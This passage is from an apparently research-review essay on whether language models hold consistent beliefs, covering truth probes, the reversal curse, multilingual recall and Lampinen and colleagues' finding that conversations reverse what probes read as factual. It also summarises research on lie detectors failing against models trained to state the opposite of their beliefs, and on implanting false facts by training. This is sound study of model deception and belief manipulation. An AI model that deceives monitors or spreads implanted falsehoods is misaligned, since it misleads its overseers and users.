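| Synthetic, with spelling like that of fictional names | 0.9% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Fictional | 2.1% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Fictional and true within the story | 1.7% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
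| Random vectors | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

The truth boundary hardly moved. Random vectors caused about as many retractions as statements did, so even the small changes may have little to do with what the statements mean.

Dies and colleagues got a very different result when they tested the models' answers. They put 100 statements from one of these groups before a question about whether a true statement was correct. With synthetic statements about cities, the median model stopped accepting about half of the true statements it had accepted before (51% or 53%, depending on the spelling). With fictional statements about cities, it stopped accepting 27%. For words, the figures were 49% and 67% with the two synthetic groups.

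The two tests change different things, so together they don't show that the models' internal representations are stable while their answers are not. Relabelling changes only the probe. The model still produces the same activations for "Surat is located in India". The low percentages mean that true statements lie well apart from the others, so a new boundary can include Norminsk without excluding Surat. In the other test, the hundred statements become part of the context and can change the activations themselves. A later case shows how far a conversation can change a probe's output. A fairer comparison would apply one fixed probe to the activations from those longer prompts.

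Retraction rates also depend heavily on the choice of probe. A mass-mean probe takes its direction from the average false vector to the average true one. With this probe, adding random vectors to the True side caused retraction rates ranging from about 30% to almost 100%. Dies and colleagues attribute these rates to the probe, since relabelling a large group shifts the averages it depends on. That seems right, but it also means that a low rate from another probe is partly due to that probe.

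A follow-up by two of the same researchers and a colleague keeps the labels fixed and looks at how beliefs bear on one another. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, begin with the statements that a probe classifies as true, which they treat as the model's beliefs. For each belief P, they take every other statement *x* that the probe doesn't classify as false, form the sentence "Given *x*, P", and apply a probe to that sentence too. They then calculate

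stability of P = number of *x* for which "Given *x*, P" scores above the belief threshold ÷ number of all such *x*

For example, if P's score stays above the threshold for 44 out of 50 other statements, its stability is 0.88, which is about what the median model averaged for cities. The median model averaged 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. The probability a probe gave to P alone typically accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in conversation in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. This connects a reading of the activations to later behaviour, which the relabelling test didn't do. The same statements also tended to be fragile in different models. That may reflect something about the models, but according to the paper it could also come from the statements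 or from using the same kind of probe throughout.

### Weighing the three explanations

For negation in the early layers, the evidence favours match, a feature that merely correlates with truth. Match explains both the perfect scores and the perfectly reversed ones, and why they occur together. A more general direction emerges in the middle layers, and the best explanation for many earlier failures is that probes trained on narrow data estimated it poorly. Marks and Tegmark found that training probes on statements together with their opposites made them more accurate on other datasets, as we would expect if the opposites cancel out features like match.

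Learning such a direction can also help a model predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line, which helped it predict the text that followed. A direction learned for this purpose might track whether the surrounding text is reliable, which is not quite the same as truth. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't be used to distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

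The evidence for several encodings comes mainly from counting, arithmetic and requests for a judgement, and the question remains open in those cases. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Junteng Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on a single task failed on others, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets did better. That suggests some shared signal, but the more broadly trained probes could also be combining several separate signals.

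Changing the activations would be more informative than training further probes. Researchers could push the vector for a statement along a direction and then ask the model whether the statement is true. If the direction encodes truth, the push should make the model more likely to call both "Paris is in Norway" and "Paris is not in Norway" true. If it encodes whether the city and country match, the push should make the model more likely to call the first statement true and less likely to call the second true.

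Marks and Tegmark carried out part of this test. They shifted the model's representations of statements about the meanings of Spanish words along directions found with other data. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model becomes as confident as it is about true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a mass-mean direction from affirmative and negated city statements together scored 0.85 for making the model treat false statements as true. Since match cancels out in that training data, this is decent evidence that the model uses something more general. But a direction from likely and unlikely text, which was a poor guide to truth, still scored 0.70. All the Spanish statements were affirmative, so the experiment did not test the case where truth and match predict opposite effects.

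Researchers could test whether a model has one encoding of truth or several by removing a truth direction. If there is only one encoding, removing the direction found with plain statements about cities should also damage the model's judgements about sums and its replies to direct questions. If there are several, removing a direction should damage the task used to find it and leave the others largely intact. Separate encodings can still agree, so finding several wouldn't show that the model has divided beliefs. Researchers would also have to find a statement that one encoding marks as true and another as false, and show that each encoding guides some of what the model does.

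Researchers would also need models whose beliefs they can check in some other way. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, after verifying the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning and on new tasks. Detectors that read activations did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification had favoured beliefs that show up there. A truth direction found in plain statements about cities could fail on such models in the same way, though the study tested lie detectors rather than truth probes.

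## The same fact asked for in different ways

Researchers can find some conflicts without a probe by asking a model for the same fact in two ways and comparing the answers. In January 2026, Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, told MIT Technology Review that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, which summarises the interview, adds that the two mechanisms "aren't connected to each other". Anthropic's own account of the experiment doesn't include that claim.

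### How Claude judges that bananas are yellow

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Claude answered "Yes", and when they changed "yellow" to "red" it answered "No". They had expected Claude to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

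Instead, they found two groups of attention heads that respond to how well the colour and the fruit fit together. At the colour word, "concordance heads" attend back to "banana" if the colour is yellow, and "discordance heads" do so if it is red. The concordance heads activate a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes", while the discordance heads activate a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No".

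To test this, the researchers left "yellow" in the prompt but changed what these heads received at that word, weakening a feature for yellow and strengthening one for red. Claude's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing a "No" to a "Yes" took a stronger intervention. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so that one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. People do something similar when they reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without multiplying. The same heads also helped Claude judge "18+5=23?", and again there was no clear sign that it had worked out the sum first.

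This is good causal evidence about how Claude judges such statements. But the experiment did not trace how Claude completes "Bananas are", so it doesn't show how much the two processes share. The two processes also give consistent answers about bananas. Separate mechanisms could produce a conflict, but showing that they do would require further evidence.

### A check that never uses the answer

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found such a conflict in four small open models. They used word problems with solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." When they changed one of the two 13s to 16, three of the models usually noticed, while the fourth, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, correctly judged both the faulty solution and the correct version in about 60% of cases. When they changed both numbers to 16, all four had serious difficulty, and Qwen's figure fell to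 about 12%. Yet every model gave the right sum every time when it had to complete the equation itself.

The models relied on attention heads in their lower and middle layers that respond when the digits of the two numbers match, whether or not the sum is right. A linear probe could read the correct sum only in higher layers, after this check. When the researchers added Qwen's layer 22 vector at the first digit of the result to its layer 1 vector at the second digit, Qwen's accuracy on the repeated errors rose by around 81 percentage points.

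Qwen's outputs are inconsistent because it gives 13 as the sum of 5 and 8 but also accepts 16. The heads that led it to accept 16 don't encode 5 + 8 as 16, though, and they would presumably have accepted 17 if it had appeared twice. The check had no access to the sum, but the model still had to give a verdict, so the missing information looked like a conflicting answer.

We should treat ChatGPT's reply of "False" to "7+8=15" with the same caution. If it would also have rejected 14 and 16, it just tended to answer "False" to questions in that form and didn't have a different answer for the sum. To show that it had one, we would need to find another number that it accepted.

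### Producing an answer and checking it

Li and colleagues measured how often models contradict their own answers. For factual questions, they had the model write one correct answer and one misleading answer, then asked it which was correct. For example, when asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, a model might write "Walter" as the correct answer and "John" as the misleading one. It is consistent if it then chooses "Walter". A model that chose at random would be consistent half of the time. They had the model choose between two answers because, if asked only whether its own answer was right, a model that always answered yes would appear perfectly consistent.

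The table gives the percentage of consistent pairs in June 2023. The average includes tasks that the table leaves out.

| Model | Factual questions | Arithmetic | Changing one number to fix an equation | Writing in a persona | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3 | 75.6 | 62.0 | 52.0 | 75.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.6 | 67.7 | 66.0 | 79.6 | 79.1 |
| Alpaca-30B | 79.9 | 53.9 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 59.9 |

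GPT-4 was consistent on about 95% of factual questions, so its average score is a poor guide to whether it had conflicting beliefs about facts. Its low scores came from other tasks, such as changing a single number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that the result became 52. A model can fail at this because it is bad at such puzzles, without having conflicting beliefs.

Li and colleagues also made Alpaca more consistent by training it only on the pairs in which its answer and its check agreed, then repeating the process. Consistency rose from 60% to 93%. The model's answers and checks both became more accurate, even though the method used no information about which answers were right.

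Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, set a stricter standard. They scored every candidate answer in two ways:

generator score = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of producing the answer

validator score = ln(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no") when asked whether the answer is right

They define a model's consistency as the correlation between the two scores over all questions and candidate answers. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.76 on questions about what kind of thing something is, but only 0.55 among correct answers and 0.45 among incorrect ones.

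The correlation can be low even when the model doesn't contradict itself. Suppose a model completes "A poodle is a kind of" with "dog" 80% of the time and "mammal" 1% of the time, but gives "yes" a probability of 95% when asked whether either answer is correct. The generator scores are 1.4 for "dog" and −4.6 for "mammal", while both validator scores are 2.9. Both answers are true and the model accepts both, but "dog" is the more natural completion.

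Olives are a better candidate for a contradiction. After "Complete the sentence: Olives are a kind of", Gemma's most likely next word was "fruit", but it answered "No" to "Do you think olives are fruit?" But olives are fruit to a botanist and not to most cooks, so the two prompts may bring out different senses of the word, and a person could give both answers without being confused.

Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models so that their "yes" scores ranked answers in the same order as their generator scores. This raised Gemma's correlation on categories to 0.94. But training can make a model's scores more consistent while making it worse at the task. On a synonym task, Gemma's correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.77, but its score for ranking correct synonyms highly fell from 17.9 to 0.02 out of 100.

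### Recall in one direction

Jack can recall Beatrice Ogden's apartment from her name, but not her name from the apartment. GPT-4 has failed in much the same way. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) report in *The Reversal Curse* that it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

The researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It was right 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for the child. It succeeded in only 33% of cases, even though they allowed ten attempts at each question and counted one correct answer as success. GPT-4 had correctly named the parent in every one of these pairs when given the child.

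GPT-4's developers may have trained it to avoid disclosing information about private individuals, which could explain some of the failures. The researchers therefore repeated the test on Llama-1 models without this training, and these were also much better at naming parents than children. The researchers warn that small changes to the prompt could improve the scores.

Their explanation is that models learn from text in the order it is written. A sentence that begins with Tom Cruise and ends with his mother's name trains a model to go from his name to hers. Only text that mentions her first trains it to go the other way, and most people who write about her probably do so because of him.

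Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what text GPT-4 was trained on, so Berglund and colleagues tested the explanation with invented people. They trained GPT-3 further on short statements, some with the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and others with the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order.

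| Order in training | Accuracy when asked in that order | Accuracy when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The training also included other facts in both orders, to teach the model that such statements can be reversed, but neither this nor larger models nor more data helped. In the reverse direction, the right name was no more likely than a random name from the training set. This bears on divided belief because, if a rival answer had merely outweighed the right name, the right name should still have scored above a random one, as "Apple" presumably would when GPT-2 copies "Google" from the prompt.

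Changing how models are trained can improve their scores on reversal tests. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy for GLM on a test where Llama scored 0%, and attributes the gap to the models' different training objectives. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once in normal order and once reversed, while keeping chosen parts such as names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues argue that adding more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

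A newer model might therefore name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son because it has read more sentences that mention her first, even if it is no better at reversing facts in general. Newer models can also learn from the published example itself, so invented people make a fairer test.

### An access table for one fact

The results for GPT-4 fill in part of an access table for the fact that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother.

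| Elicitation condition | Information available to GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Given his name, asked for his mother | She is Mary Lee Pfeiffer | GPT-4's answer |
| Given her name, asked for her son | Not enough to name him | GPT-4's failure to answer correctly |
| Given a sentence stating the fact, asked for her son | He is Tom Cruise | GPT-4's general ability to reverse statements in its prompt |

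The table could include rows for judging the statement true or false, or for answering in another language, only if someone tested GPT-4 on this fact in those conditions. Success with other celebrities would not be enough, because the table is meant to show what GPT-4 can access about this one.

The second row lacks information that the first contains but doesn't contradict it, so GPT-4 is in Jack's position rather than Lewis's. To resemble Lewis, it would need to believe that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was someone else.

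Even a wrong name would not settle whether the model holds a rival belief, because a model that has to answer may guess. Asking the question in several wordings would help to tell a guess from a belief. A model that gives a different name each time is probably guessing. The case for a rival belief is stronger if the model keeps giving the same wrong name and also uses it in other answers, such as when asked which films her son has appeared in.

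### One question in several languages

A model may answer the same factual question differently in different languages. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) gives the example of "What is the main religion in Thailand?", which has one correct answer. According to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), bilingual people tend to remember something better in the language in which they learned it, but they can usually recall it in their other language too. Models transfer facts between languages less reliably than people do.

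Several studies have looked for the point where recall goes wrong. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) describes recall in three stages. The model first processes the relation in the question, then finds the answer in a form that doesn't belong to the target language, and finally converts it into that language. In the wrong answers the paper examined, the middle layers often processed the fact much as they did in correct ones. The error came in the final layers, where a wrong word in the target language became more likely than the right one.

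*Paths Not Taken* also finds that models first retrieve facts in a form close to English and translate them in later layers, and that either step can fail. The model may not form the correct English answer, or it may form it and then produce a wrong answer in the target language.

In the first kind of failure, the model is like a speaker who knows the answer but chooses the wrong word for it. The word conflicts with what the middle layers encoded, but there is little reason to think it expresses a second belief about Thailand. In the second kind, the model doesn't retrieve the fact when asked the question, which is missing access unless the model consistently gives another answer in that language.

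A model may answer inconsistently across languages partly because it doesn't connect the different names for the same thing. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models gave more consistent answers across languages when they represented the same person, place or thing similarly in each. Bringing these representations closer together also made recall more consistent. If a model doesn't connect a country's name in one language with its name in English, it may be unable to recall facts that it learned mostly from English text.

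*PolyFact* (2026) cites evidence that further training on translated texts can improve a model's translation without improving its recall of facts across languages. It tests another remedy, reinforcement learning that pools rewards across languages. To measure consistency, it compares the model's ranked lists of candidate answers in two languages. This can reveal partial agreement that comparing only first choices would miss, such as when the correct answer ranks first in one language and a close second in the other.

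A model could still hold genuinely conflicting beliefs in different languages. If it did, it should also get related facts, such as Thailand's religious holidays, wrong in one language but right in English.

### When reasoning before the answer helps

A model can often write out some working before it answers. How much this helps should depend on whether the working can reach the missing information. The following are predictions from the mechanisms above, not measured results.

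Sums should be the easy case. If Qwen writes "5 + 8 = 13" before judging whether 16 is right, the number 13 enters the next forward pass at the first layer, where the check can use it. Bertolazzi and colleagues moved a vector to get the same effect, which here comes from ordinary text generation. But the model has to work out the sum again, because if it only rereads a solution in which the same mistake appears twice, the matching numbers may still lead it to accept the mistake.

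When asked a question in another language, a model could translate it into English, write down the answer in English and translate that back. This should help when the model forms the right English answer but loses it in the final layers. It should also help when the model fails to connect a foreign name with its English equivalent but can translate the name when it writes the translation out. It won't help if the model can't recall the fact in English either.

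Reversed facts are harder. GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if it first wrote that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but to write that sentence it has to produce Tom Cruise's name. It could list famous actors and recall each one's mother until it found Pfeiffer, and a hint that her son is a film star would make this search practical. For the parent of someone obscure, the list would be far too long.

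## A conversation that reverses what is encoded as factual

A model's answer can depend on the preceding conversation as well as the wording of the question. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked the same questions after different conversations. They found that a few exchanges could reverse many of the answers given by Google's Gemma 3 27B, along with a probe's classification of which answers were factual.

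### Scoring both answers

The team had a language model write yes-or-no questions on each topic and then rewrite each one to make the opposite answer correct, so that a general preference for "Yes" or "No" wouldn't help. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" or "Are you a large language model?" Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are conscious experiences).

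Like Burns and colleagues, they paired each question with both "Yes" and "No". They added each answer to the end of the conversation as if Gemma had said it, and saved the residual stream at the answer word. This gave them a vector even for the answer Gemma wouldn't have chosen. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the generic questions to score factual answers above non-factual ones, and kept the other 10% for testing.

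To summarise the probe's scores on a set of questions, they calculated

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, factual answer) − φ(*q*, non-factual answer)]

where φ is the probe's score for an answer and the sum runs over all the questions *q* in the set. Here is an example with two invented questions and invented scores.

| Question | Factual answer | Scores before the conversation (factual, non-factual) | Difference | Scores after it | Difference |
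|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can opening a chakra cure an infection? | No | 2, −2 | 4 | −3, 1 | −4 |
| Does the word "chakra" come from Sanskrit? | Yes | 1, −1 | 2 | 0, −1 | 1 |
| Margin | | | 6 | | −3 |

A negative margin means the non-factual answers score higher overall, but not necessarily on every question. In the example, the probe still ranks the answers about Sanskrit correctly after the conversation. Like AUROC, the margin stays the same if every score rises or falls by the same amount.

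### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues trained the probe on questions with no preceding conversation, then tested it after a short script in which a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees, then says that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is bigger than the Sun. The instruction alone made the probe much worse at separating factual from non-factual answers, and after the two examples it ranked non-factual answers above factual ones. A similar probe for ethical questions also reversed, as did both kinds of probe in another model, Qwen3 14B.

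This is poor evidence that Gemma's beliefs about science had changed, because it was following the user's instructions. The accuracy of its own answers on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and a model that followed the instructions perfectly would score zero. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had found something closer to the answer the model is supposed to give. Developers train chatbots to answer truthfully, so in most conversations that answer is also the factual one, just as truth and match always agree in affirmative statements.

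They therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the probe's training data, still labelled by the real facts. For example, "No" is the factual answer to whether the Earth is larger than the Sun in both versions, although the expected answer on opposite day is "Yes". A probe that followed the expected answer would get the opposite-day examples wrong, so training now favours a direction that works in both situations.

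This was a sensible correction, and Lampinen and colleagues used the new probe for their main experiments. But the correction rules out only features that reverse on opposite day. Another feature could match the facts in both training conditions and still stop matching them in a long conversation.

### Consciousness and chakras

The main experiments used two longer conversations. In one, which Shanahan and Singler had published earlier, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma did not write either conversation, but Lampinen and colleagues presented the model's side of each as Gemma's own.

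The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct. A dash marks a combination that the researchers did not report.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of model it is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | — |
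| Chakras | 77.8% | — | — | 0% |

The probe's margins likewise stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about each conversation's topic. Gemma's answers and the probe both changed during the conversation but mostly agreed with each other at each stage, so this isn't a case of a probe finding the right answer while the model gives a wrong one.

Guessing would give 50% on balanced questions, so an accuracy of 36.4% could mean that Gemma had reversed some answers and kept others. A score of 0% means it gave the wrong answer every time, which confusion alone wouldn't produce. The chakra conversation also affected the results on questions about what kind of model Gemma is, perhaps because the model in the script had claimed to be a god.

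Some of the consciousness questions also lack an agreed answer. For example, no existing test can settle whether Gemma experiences qualia. The researchers counted a denial as factual, but Gemma may deny having experiences mainly because its developers trained it to. Its fall to 36.4% therefore shows that it moved away from the answers the researchers had marked as correct, but not that it moved from true answers to false ones.

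Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra conversation partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers. This makes the reversal there much harder to explain as a reasonable change of view on an open question. Gemma might still have answered some questions as if they were about what believers in chakras teach, much as someone might call an olive a fruit in one conversation and not in another. If so, some of its answers could be wrong without any change in what it encodes about the body.

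The reversal was visible about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probe could read factuality, and it continued through the later layers. In Halawi and colleagues' experiments, late attention heads lowered an accuracy that the middle layers had reached, but in Gemma no layer ranked the answers correctly before a later one reversed them. The probe had learned only from generic questions, so the original ranking might still exist along another direction.

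Gemma 3 12B showed a similar but somewhat weaker reversal, while the 4B model's readings hardly changed. Lampinen and colleagues could not tell whether size mattered or whether the smallest model was worse at following a long context. They could not repeat the longer tests with Qwen3 14B, because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation.

### Playing a part

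Lampinen and colleagues think Gemma's activations change to fit the role it is playing, rather than because of a deeper change in what the model knows or believes. Their best evidence is a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's reading switched back and forth with the side Gemma was presenting.

Two other results fit this explanation. The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so it made little difference whether Gemma wrote its lines or only read lines attributed to it. The researchers also tested adding an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the user says that this has been an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the chakra margin considerably back towards the factual answers, but not above zero.

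They also had the model write science-fiction stories at the user's request. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun had very little effect on the probe. One about a conscious language model named Gemma had somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did. Writing about consciousness is therefore not enough to cause a full reversal, even when the conscious character is called Gemma.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that playing a role was not enough to reverse a truth probe in Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed the model to be each of 15 historical characters, some of them general types from an era, and it identified itself as the character every time. They then compared false statements that the character would have accepted with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Charles Darwin,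 for example, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. The accepted falsehoods scored higher than the rejected ones for all 15 characters, but they remained close to the false end of the scale.

Where the activations were read probably doesn't explain why the studies' results differ. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a user's statement, and Lampinen and colleagues read them at the model's own answer, but Sturgeon and colleagues found nearly the same results when they put the statements in the model's turn. A more promising explanation is that an instruction to be Darwin makes the pretence obvious, as a request for a story does, while the chakra conversation leads the model into its role gradually. The two studies also used different models and probes, so testing this would require giving both kinds of prompt to the same model and reading its activations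 with the same probe.

### Evidence about which role to play

A context can change a model's role without giving it any evidence about the subject under discussion. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions with answers from a character such as a narcissist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. They treat each example as evidence that this is the character to present:

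log odds of the character = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

Here *b* is the log odds before any examples, *N* is the number of examples, γ sets how much they count, and α makes later examples count for less. Suppose *b* is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. With no examples, the model answers in character about 2% of the time. With 4 examples the log odds are −2, which is a probability of 12%. With 16 they are 0, or 50%, and with 36 they are 2, or 88%. So behaviour can change suddenly even though the evidence builds up gradually. A fuller equation that includes the effect of steering predicted the model's probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98.

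Bigelow and colleagues call this a change in the model's belief, but the belief is about which character fits the conversation. A narcissist's answers are good evidence that a narcissist is speaking, but not that he is better than everyone else. Similarly, a model calling itself a god is evidence about the kind of conversation Gemma is in, but not evidence that chakras heal people.

Lampinen and colleagues have not established how the activations change. The activations may track how reliable the surrounding text is, as in the one-layer model of Ravfogel and colleagues. Real text could encourage this too, since two events mentioned in the same news article were both certainly false about twice as often as they would be by chance. But in the one-layer model, a false statement made the next true answer less certain even on an unrelated subject, whereas Gemma's encoding of generic facts hardly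 changed. Gemma would therefore have to track something narrower, such as how reliable a speaker is on a particular topic.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested few conversations and concepts. Because they read the activations after supplying an answer, they couldn't easily check whether what the probe reads affects Gemma's output. Asking the question may itself have changed Gemma's role.

They therefore ran a separate steering experiment at the position just before the answer. They found a direction that predicted "Yes" answers to generic questions and pushed Gemma's activations along it. This made "Yes" more likely when there was no prior conversation, but made "No" more likely after the chakra conversation. After the consciousness conversation, the push had a similar effect to the one it had with no prior conversation. So an intervention that works in short tests may have the opposite effect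 later in a conversation, though this experiment doesn't show that the direction found by the main probe controls Gemma's answers.

### Changes in stated views

Similar changes occur in what newer commercial models say and do. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. They also had the models complete tasks in which a choice implied a view, much as booking a vegan restaurant might suggest support for veganism. They did not examine the models' activations.

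| Model | Activity between the two tests | Stated views that changed | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Ten rounds of debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5 | Hearing one-sided factual arguments | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Ten rounds of debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4 | Reading long political texts | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5 | Researching political topics online | 1.7% | 9.9% |

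The debates concerned moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests, while the reading and research concerned political questions, so the rows aren't directly comparable. GPT-5's 1.7% suggests that its stated political views rarely change just because someone asks twice. Its views on moral dilemmas may be less stable to begin with.

Claude's choices also changed, which makes it harder to dismiss these changes as mere talk. But its choices changed more often than its stated views, so measuring one is not a substitute for measuring the other. In the persuasion tests, stated views changed early, while choices changed more as the conversation went on.

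A model that changes its view after a good argument may be doing what it should. Geng and colleagues tested whether information about a topic caused the changes by removing the sentences most similar to that topic from the texts the model read. Grok 4 still changed its view in 90% of cases after they removed the 200 most similar sentences from conservative texts. They conclude that the general framing of the texts matters more than specific information.

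Their other results make this less certain. When Grok was given only the 200 closest sentences, its view also changed in 90% of cases, so the relevant sentences were enough on their own. A long book can also contain reasons for a policy in sentences that never mention it. With progressive texts, the change was 83.3% when they removed 100 sentences but only 53.4% when they removed 200.

Low ability can also look like an unstable belief. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using multiple-choice questions on which any option counts as correct, and checking whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as the context grows. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics helped. Models with that training also made more logical errors, so a model's beliefs can become more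 consistent without its reasoning looking more consistent.

### Updating on evidence or switching fragments

To say whether a model should have changed its mind, we need to know what the evidence supports. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which a program can work out exactly what the evidence supports. In one, a model must track which rules could explain a series of labelled examples. Suppose the possible rules are "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is greater than 10", and the model learns that 3, 8, 1 follows the rule. Only the second rule remains possible. Another example such as 9, 4, 2 changes nothing. But if the user corrects the first label to "does not follow the rule" before giving that second example, only the first rule remains. A remark that an expert prefers one of the rules should make no difference.

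Qwen3.5-9B failed to keep an unchanged set of rules in 47.0% of these puzzles and failed to revise the set after a correction in 60.0%. In 83.7%, irrelevant remarks led it to a wrong answer where it had been right without them. Appeals to authority were the most harmful of these remarks. Xu and colleagues used a strict count, in which a puzzle was failed if the model made the error in any of several attempts. Training that rewarded the model for tracking the possible rules cut the 83.7% figure to 18.6%, though it included no irrelevant remarks.

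These failures show that text can change a model's conclusions without providing evidence, but a model with a single set of beliefs could also lose track of the rules or trust an expert too much. Fragmented beliefs should produce a more specific pattern, in which the model gives one answer in one situation, a different answer in another, and the first answer again when the first situation returns, without learning anything new about the subject.

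Gemma's argument with itself comes closest to this. As the argument continues, the context includes more of what both sides have said, so someone weighing all of it should gradually settle on a view, or at least stop changing with each speaker. Gemma's readings kept switching, as Lewis's directions did between the street and the train. But the switching could also mean that Gemma gave too much weight to whatever it had read last. Researchers could check this by stopping the argument at one point and putting the same question to each speaker. The preceding argument would be identical, so any difference in the answers would have to come from the role.

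Starting a new conversation would not show whether Gemma had updated its beliefs or switched between fragments. The new conversation would contain no trace of the old one, so Gemma's original answers would return in either case. By contrast, a dog that salivates at the bell again when it returns to the first room still remembers the second room.

The argument also does fairly well on the first test drawn from Norby. A label tells us which side Gemma is presenting, so we can predict its answers without looking at them first. The chakra conversation is less clear because it has no such label, and inferring Gemma's role from its claims about chakras would make the explanation circular.

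On the second test, the results look more like acceptance, because the chakra answers depend on a particular kind of conversation, general facts stay mostly intact, and a critical review partly undoes the change. But the margin remained negative after the review, and Lampinen and colleagues tested only yes-or-no answers. A more informative test would be to tell Gemma at the end of the chakra conversation that the user's friend really has an infection and ask what the friend should do. If Gemma recommended a doctor, it was probably only playing along. If it recommended treating the infection by opening a chakra, that would be better evidence of belief, though the belief might be only its persona's.

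## Beliefs that researchers put in by training

Researchers can't look up exactly what Gemma learned about chakras before the conversation that reversed its answers. They can avoid this problem by choosing a falsehood, training it into a model and then testing where it turns up. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false facts, most of them in Llama 3.3 70B. These included plausible claims, such as a recent political event that didn't happen, and absurd ones, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

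### Three ways to implant a fact

One of the false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact, the researchers had a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, including background and some of its implications. They then compared three methods of getting a model to believe the fact.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made the strongest case it could for the fact in 20 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), and the researchers kept the prompt that worked best.

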